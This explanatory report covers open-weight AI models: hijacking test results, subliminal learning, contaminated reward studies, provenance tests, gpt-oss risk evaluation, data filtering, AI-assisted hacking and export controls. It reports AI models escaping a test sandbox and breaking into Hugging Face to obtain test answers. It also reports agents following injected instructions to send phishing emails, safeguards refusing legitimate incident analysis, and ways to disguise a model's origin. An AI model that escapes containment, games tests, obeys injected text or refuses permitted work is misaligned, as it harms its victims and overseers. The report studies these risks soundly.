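One group of tests concerned hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in a text rather than those of its user. In NIST's earlier hijacking tests, agents worked with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. Agents based on the R1 update, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on login details within the simulation. When testers used a common technique for getting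 round safeguards, the R1 update complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI tested models on political narratives with 190 questions and reported that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as American ones, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. The rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, and 2% to 3% for American models. By these figures, V3.1 repeated such claims roughly twice as often as American models in English, and four to six times as often in Chinese.

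In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these figures aren't comparable with September's.

The two 2026 evaluations no longer cover the subject. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May, covers ability and cost. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute, followed in July. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

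CAISI's political test looked for Chinese government claims but not US government claims, so it can't show which country's models are more neutral overall. The September announcement was also openly partisan, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result is harder to dismiss than the political results, because whether an agent sends a phishing email is not a matter of political opinion.

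These evaluations covered only models as their developers released them, not R1 1776 or Cursor's Composer 2. A derivative might resist hijacking better than its base if its maker trained it to, or worse if the new training weakened the base's resistance. The results give buyers a reason to test a derivative directly, since they don't show how it would perform.

### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the method with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The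 student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found that this happened mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it generates. A student with nearly the same weights can learn to imitate those digits through the same internal change, and so acquire the preference too. In a model from another family, the same digits have no such connection to cats.

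Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but only 12.9% when tested without it.

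This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, though it may still matter for derivatives. Most Qwen derivatives are adapters, and their makers may well use text from one Qwen model to train another. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning methods aren't public. But censored answers included openly in the training data seem more dangerous. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 of them, and anyone who read the training set could have found them.

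### Spurious rewards

A shared base can also mislead researchers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2, an American model with public training data, improved little or got worse.

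Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well.

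Other researchers suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new set of problems that Qwen couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that such training leads Qwen to retrieve stored answers.

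Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's improvement, but perhaps not all of it. A third group reported gains in some stronger models outside the Qwen family and calculated that clipping was too weak to have caused them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which can shift the starting score that researchers measure improvement against. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) described random-reward training on OLMo 2, in which two versions of the model changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical attempts and rewards. When the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens, adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem changed the result greatly.

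### When many derivatives share one base

Developers and researchers build on Qwen so often that they can easily mistake a peculiarity of Qwen for a fact about language models in general. The s1 researchers, for example, tested a Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024, which took place months before Alibaba released that model, so memorised problems might have contributed to the improvement they saw. *Checking the Checkers* found that Llama 3.1 8B was harder to train to exploit errors in a scoring program than Qwen models of similar size. Repeating an experiment on Llama or OLMo, with problems newer than the models, is a much better check for such effects than repeating it on ten Qwen derivatives, which does little to rule them out.

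Products can share faults in the same way. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that a base model's refusals may restrict speech in every product that uses it, without users knowing why. Security flaws could spread similarly. An attacker can download a popular base model, spend weeks looking for text that hijacks it, and then try that text on commercial derivatives. It won't work on all of them, but the attacker does most of the work only once. Even if the developer corrects the flaw in its next release, existing derivatives keep it until their makers retrain them.

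Shared blind spots matter most when one model checks another. Suppose three models each miss 10% of the errors in a piece of code. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of the errors. If they have inherited the same blind spots, they will all miss the same 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real derivatives of one base fall somewhere in between, depending on how much their makers changed them. A company that wants a second opinion is therefore better off with a checker from a different family, even if that model scores slightly lower.

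### Testing where a model came from

To avoid shared faults, a buyer has to know what a model was built on, and base-model tags are often missing or wrong. The best evidence is in the weights. Ko compared each edited model with its original, one table of weights at a time. In the Qwen pair, 144 tables differed and the rest were byte-for-byte identical. Two companies training models separately would never produce the same large table by chance.

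Full fine-tuning can alter every table of weights, so a derivative may have no exact matches with its base model. An investigator can then measure the correlation between the two models' weights. Most fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, so the correlation stays strong, whereas separately trained models should show almost none. Quantisation adds small errors but shouldn't hide the relationship.

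Someone who wants to conceal a model's origin can make it harder to detect by comparing weights. Swapping two rows in one table of weights, along with the matching columns in the next, changes the file without changing the model's answers. A simple comparison would then fail, although a more careful one could search for the rearrangement. Heavy retraining also weakens the match. Comparing weights can't reveal a teacher model, meaning one whose outputs were used to train the model in question.

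If a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders have to rely on weaker clues to its base model. Composer 2's tokeniser matched Kimi's, but a company can also use another developer's tokeniser in a model it trains from scratch. Asking the model who made it is even less reliable. In one of Naseh and colleagues' tests, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 identified itself as DeepSeek-R1, although its weights came from Qwen or Llama.

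Political answers are also a poor test of a model's origin. Judged by them, R1 1776 at full precision would appear to have no Chinese origins, while Nvidia's Bolt, asked about Taiwan in simplified characters, could be mistaken for a Chinese derivative. Memorised text may survive fine-tuning better. A model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B could probably still complete the text of many MATH-500 problems from memory, but so could an unrelated model whose developer had trained it on the same test.

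Even a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of unrelated models could falsely flag nearly 30,000 if someone ran it on all 3 million public models on the Hub. It would be more useful for checking a particular suspicion, such as the one that the identifier in Cursor's API had already raised.

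## OpenAI's gpt-oss: safeguards and misuse after release

A derivative can inherit its base model's political slant and security flaws, but it may not inherit the safeguards, because further training can weaken the model's refusals. Because of this risk, before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous an outsider could make the larger one. It concluded that publishing the model would add little to what existing models offered.

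Other researchers have tried to make safeguards last by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. This has worked well for biology in small models. But the clearest reports of misuse since then concern hacking, and they rarely establish whether the attacker used an open model.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers objected that this tested only the published version. They wanted to know how much harm a skilled attacker could do after retraining the model. They imagined a group with machine-learning expertise, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then acted as that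 group, using OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

OpenAI judges such dangers against a level it calls High. A model reaches it in biology by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3, its closed reasoning model, below High in both fields, but treated the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. The researchers compared their retrained model with o3 and three open models: the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. The table shows the results for the version trained for biology.

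| What the test measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1 |
| Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Explaining failures in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
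| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above R1 |

The training raised many biology scores substantially, partly because the retrained model answered questions that the released version refuses. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a skill needed to get experiments working. SecureBio's tests are less reassuring than OpenAI's own because the retrained model matched o3 in them. Nobody knows exactly how far o3 was below OpenAI's High capability threshold, so the margin may have been small.

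The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The researchers used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text, and five simulated computer networks. After training on 264 puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error and every version scored below o3. No model, including o3, succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. Most failures reflected weaknesses in general skills more than hacking ability. The model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, so the researchers weren't surprised that extra hacking practice made little difference.

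Repeated attempts could partly make up for this weakness. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its owner.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b's scores on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

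OpenAI was judging its own product, and a real attacker might find better data or software than its researchers did. But the researchers retrained only gpt-oss, and the three rival open models might have scored higher with the same treatment. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to those models, which strengthens OpenAI's case for releasing it.

### Added risk and the moving baseline

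OpenAI's case for release, much like NTIA's comparison, depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds given what people can already do. If attackers can get the same help from a model they have already downloaded, withholding a new one prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else.

The answer depends on what counts as already available. Anyone can download Kimi K2, so comparing gpt-oss with it is straightforward. The researchers used o3 as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. That comparison is weaker because OpenAI can still cut off an o3 customer.

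Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run and adapt a model, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only the larger model because it was more capable. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is downloaded more often and needs far less hardware. A weaker model that many more people can use might add more risk in some areas, such as routine fraud, than a stronger one that needs a data-centre GPU.

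Small additions also accumulate. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test and the best open model scores 50. A new release that scores 53 adds three points, so its developer can reasonably call the added risk small. If nine more releases each add three points, the last one reaches 80, although every developer could make the same argument.

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and recommend considering absolute risk alongside added risk. OpenAI's High threshold limits absolute risk, since a model can reach it even if it is only slightly more capable than its predecessors. But an absolute limit works only if every leading developer observes it. Once one company has published a model above the limit, the next can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, and a company that holds back loses customers without making anyone much safer. Although added risk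 is a sensible way to judge a single release, it is therefore a poor way to decide how much risk a series of releases should be allowed to reach.

The baseline set by existing open models has risen quickly in cybersecurity. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues considered every model they had evaluated to be meaningfully below High. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 the following January. An independent evaluation described by Lawfare found it competitive with closed models released up to two months earlier on structured security tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that by June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was warning that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of closed ones such as Anthropic's Mythos. A model that would have been a large advance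 on the open models of August 2025 might now add a negligible amount to what is already available.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could be kept from learning such information. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some learned from ordinary data, and others from data that excluded biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

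Their filter has two steps. A program first searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", and about 92% of documents contain too few to need further checks. A small language model then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous, using less than 1% of the computing that the main training takes. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document the word search had flagged. These made up about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase, and many were presumably harmless.

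To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions that stand in for it. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original multiple-choice version, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which a model rates each possible answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense and reading did not clearly fall.

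The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the study. Safeguards that developers add after the main training tend to fail within a few hundred steps.

Most people who make derivatives have no interest in biological weapons, so safeguards are more often tested by harmless retraining than by deliberate attempts to remove them. When the researchers continued training their models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking, a leading alternative safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

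Determined attackers may be harder to stop. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text used in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can train for that long could probably afford to continue. They expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle. The harmless WMDP questions and texts alone cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two defences complement each other, but no tested combination withstood further training and helpful text in the prompt at the same time.

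It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper for a model can also read it, so the model may add little. But experts search for answers in their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore calls for experiments that give the same search tools to models with and without the relevant knowledge and compare them on realistic tasks. It also describes finding a lasting defence against this use of outside information as an unsolved problem.

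Filtering training data seems to keep models from learning particular facts, but not from behaving harmfully. Other teams that removed toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without any specialised knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

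### Newer methods and what developers use

Two later studies make filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a general article could stay in the data even if one sentence had to be removed. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities.

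The effect of filtering also grew with model size. The largest filtered models needed 7,000 times as much computing as unfiltered ones to reach the same level in medicine. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be of little use. But the largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), and nobody has publicly shown that the trend continues to models the size of gpt-oss-120b.

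*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach: keeping the unwanted text in the training data but steering what the model learns from it into a designated set of weights, which the developer then sets to zero. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this lost less general knowledge than filtering did when some documents were mislabelled. That matters because no filter can sort billions of documents perfectly. In principle, a developer could also reserve the complete model for approved biologists and publish only the reduced one.

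Data filtering has had less encouraging results for specialised models trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary text. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that filtering may not be very effective for these models, since the excluded knowledge sometimes returned quickly. The October 2026 study of protein models notes that the Scale Labs paper had no unfiltered model for comparison, so it can't show how much the filter achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still considers filtering promising for open-weight models, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as difficulties.

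OpenAI removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from gpt-oss's training data, reusing filters from its closed GPT-4o model. It also roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets. To check the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. The two did about equally well in biology.

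This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model that reads half of a large collection of biology texts can probably still learn most of what the collection contains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their strictest filter flagged. OpenAI's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the threat filters. Still, the result means that a statement such as "we filtered the data" gives outsiders little idea of what a model doesn't know.

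Anthropic has also tested filtering, by training pairs of models with and without text on such weapons. It found that its most accurate filter, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on all its training data, but that a much smaller model was nearly as good. O'Brien and colleagues cite brief statements about filtering from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None of the companies gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had measured the effect. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

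Their examples, from August 2025, include no Chinese developer, although most new derivatives by then started from Chinese models. Even if every American company filtered its open models thoroughly, someone looking for an unfiltered base model could choose one from another country.

The experiments also concern biology and medicine, not hacking. A model must understand software flaws to write secure code, so removing that knowledge would probably damage the programming ability that many customers want most. Filtering is therefore least developed for hacking, where misuse of AI is best documented.

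### Cyberattacks with cheap models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that cyberattacks carried out with AI had risen markedly since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes automated tools that security testers built to probe their clients' systems and that criminals now use against others. The tools direct a language model to search a target's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The consequences ranged from outages to compromised systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The officials attributed the low cost of the attacks to combining these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

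The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the tools are noisy and so easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. In these cases, AI mainly adds speed, persistence and low cost. That can still cause a great deal of harm, because many organisations have relied on attackers not having time to find a forgotten password or an unprotected server.

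Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. According to Johnson, a skilled user with good supporting software can turn even an easily available open model, such as DeepSeek's, into a powerful hacking tool. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions to a model that Johnson doesn't identify, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

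None of these accounts names gpt-oss. This doesn't prove that criminals avoid it, since investigators often don't know which model an attacker used.

### Which model did the attacker use?

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, took several credentials and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company didn't know whether the agent ran on a closed model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an unrestricted open one.

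Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their refusals reduced. The models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

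Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but couldn't identify the model from them. A victim sees commands arriving over a network, and these may look much the same whichever model wrote them. OpenAI could identify the models because it had run them itself. If an attacker runs an open model on a private server, no developer has records to check, so investigators would need to seize the server or find some trace the attacker left behind.

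This skews the available statistics. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's reports on criminal use of AI cover only its own models. The reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because some may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

The NCSC's statement doesn't resolve the question either, because it mentions open models and illegal resellers together, and the published accounts give no separate figures. Illegal resellers offer unauthorised API access to models, including closed ones. If most attackers rely on resellers, closed developers could reduce attacks by checking customers' identities and shutting accounts, as Anthropic does against distillation, but those measures would do little if most attackers run open models themselves. The rise since September is therefore good evidence that cheap access to AI helps attackers, but weak evidence of how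 much open weights add.

### Open models in defence

To investigate the intrusion, Hugging Face staff first sent the attack records to leading closed models, which were Anthropic's Opus and Fable according to Fortune (2026). The models' safeguards blocked many of the requests because they couldn't distinguish analysing an attack from planning one. Hugging Face then switched to Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the records within the company's systems. With the model's help, the team reconstructed the attack in hours, work it said would usually take days.

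This account is better supported than most claims about the defensive value of open models, because Hugging Face describes the specific task, the model it used and the alternative that failed. The company hosts open models, so it has an interest in promoting them. But it also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and it advised other organisations to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

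David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar claim that month, saying that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacks was arguing against restrictions on open models at the time, and his social media post is much weaker evidence than Hugging Face's account.

Closed developers can also make exceptions for defenders. After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for such work. That could remove much of GLM-5.2's advantage, at least for organisations that get approval before they need it. They would still have to send records of an attack, possibly including their own passwords, to another company's servers.

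## China's and America's attempts to restrict open weights

By December 2026 neither China nor the United States had banned open-weight models, although both had considered restricting them. China had proposed export licences for some advanced AI technology and already required exporters to register. The US had barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products and made it harder for Chinese developers to rent American chips.

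China can order a Chinese company not to publish a model, but the US can't. Most American proposals therefore concern the websites, cloud companies and customers that handle a Chinese model after its release, when thousands of people may already have copies.

### China's draft export catalogue

In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Beijing had worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could speed up cyberattacks. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that the controls under consideration covered model weights, training data and chip designs.

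On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries range from model weights to chip designs (Stan, 2026, *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*).

The catalogue is much older than the current concern about AI. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to it, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing. According to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may never export, and restricted ones, which they may export with government permission.

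The October draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 others. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists two of the prohibited AI entries: the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The restricted list includes voice-recognition technology and designs for certain AI chips.

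A researcher quoted by the newspaper summarises this as a ban on "core" large models and restrictions on "important" ones, which makes the draft sound stricter than it probably is. DeepSeek and Alibaba are unlikely to have trained their public models on state secrets, so the ban shouldn't affect them. The restricted list matters more to them. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the draft as targeting the best models, which foreign developers also want most. If the final rule uses a ranking, a model could need a licence when it is new and become freely exportable once better ones appear. The commerce ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

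The entries on hacking may be difficult to apply. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, but only restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A capable coding model can often do both, and people may make the same initial request whether they want to repair a flaw or exploit it. A strict reading could therefore prohibit the export of a strong general-purpose model, even though its developer built it to write ordinary software.

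### Open releases under the draft

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer session published by the state broadcaster, the commerce ministry said the draft would judge different ways of supplying a model by whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How a Chinese company supplies a model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | No export licence |
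| As a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | No export licence |
| By publishing the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| By running a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| By installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |

The ministry said exporters with an automatic licence could proceed almost as soon as they filed the paperwork. Chinese companies could also use this procedure to have chips made abroad or to do joint research with foreign partners. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* notes that the vast majority of AI technologies would need no licence.

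Under these rules, a developer must apply for a licence to install a restricted model privately for a German bank, but it gets a licence automatically if it publishes the same weights for the whole world. The bank can then download the model without involving the Chinese government. The ministry presents the automatic licence as support for open-source AI. A developer can also avoid licences altogether by keeping its weights in China and selling access through an API, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max.

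The draft also excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. The weights of R1, Qwen3 and other published models should therefore be exempt, along with the copies and derivatives that people outside China have made. An unpublished Chinese fine-tune of a public model could still fall under the rules if it contains new restricted technology.

The government could intervene in a new model's release only just before publication, and under the draft it would normally let the release go ahead. But because every developer of a restricted model would have to apply first, officials could become much stricter without a new law, by handling applications differently. That would give Beijing more influence over future open models than the word "automatic" suggests.

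### Registration by DeepSeek and MiniMax

Registration became compulsory on the day China published the draft and will remain so until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. Companies must also register exports they had begun but not completed. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

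Exporters use the form to state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value of the export. Those questions make sense for a contract with one customer, but weights on the Hugging Face Hub are free and have no particular recipient or destination. The government can learn from the form that a release is coming, but not who will use the model.

Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. In *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports that MiniMax's registration covered some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and overseas licensing. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so MiniMax may have included recent models because it also licenses them commercially, or to be safe.

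*China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, describes the outcome as an approval, but the official announcement only requires companies to register and mentions no government decision. The two companies had therefore completed a temporary procedure, and it is not yet known how easily they will obtain licences under the final catalogue.

The publicity was probably meant to calm foreign customers. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state-linked account said AI companies could keep commercialising their products "as usual". An analyst at a brokerage told Cailian Press (财联社) that many foreign customers had been waiting to see how risky Chinese models would become. The founder of an AI start-up said smaller companies had held back abroad because they had to guess what the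 rules allowed.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and it is unclear what the ministries have decided since. Open releases continued during and after the consultation. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Alibaba published its first open Qwen4 model on 4 December.

### The US rule that exempted published weights

The United States tried to control model weights earlier than China, but it exempted open ones. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of this rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

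A developer could still publish the weights of a model above that threshold without a licence. The department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. US export law also generally doesn't restrict published information, since a licence requirement can't stop foreigners from getting something anyone can download.

Composer 2 took an estimated 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than a quarter of the threshold, so Cursor could have sent the model's private weights to a foreign data centre without a licence.

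The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* endorsed open models, saying that they were valuable to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that they could become global standards. It recommended giving researchers better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models, but let each developer decide whether to publish its models.

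Both the American rule and China's draft exempt weights that are already public. A company could free a new model from the American controls simply by publishing its weights, whereas the Chinese draft would require a licence before publication, even if the government granted it automatically.

### American proposals after Kimi K3

Neither the Biden rule nor the Action Plan gave the US a way to limit Americans' use of Chinese weights. Some politicians had wanted one since DeepSeek released R1. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics said the bill could make downloading DeepSeek a crime. Congress didn't act on it at the time.

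Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate. Press reports described four options: adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, banning government purchases of their models, issuing security advisories, and making the companies that host the models liable for harm.

The Entity List proposal was the most advanced. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, before Kimi K3 came out, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Anthropic alleged large-scale distillation, many people expected the government to list the accused developers. As of 15 October it had not done so, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

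In October the US government banned federal civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products and services. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, reported on 20 October that China's foreign and commerce ministries had accused Washington of using national security as a pretext, and that the commerce ministry had threatened to respond to any substantive harm. Texas and New York had barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025.

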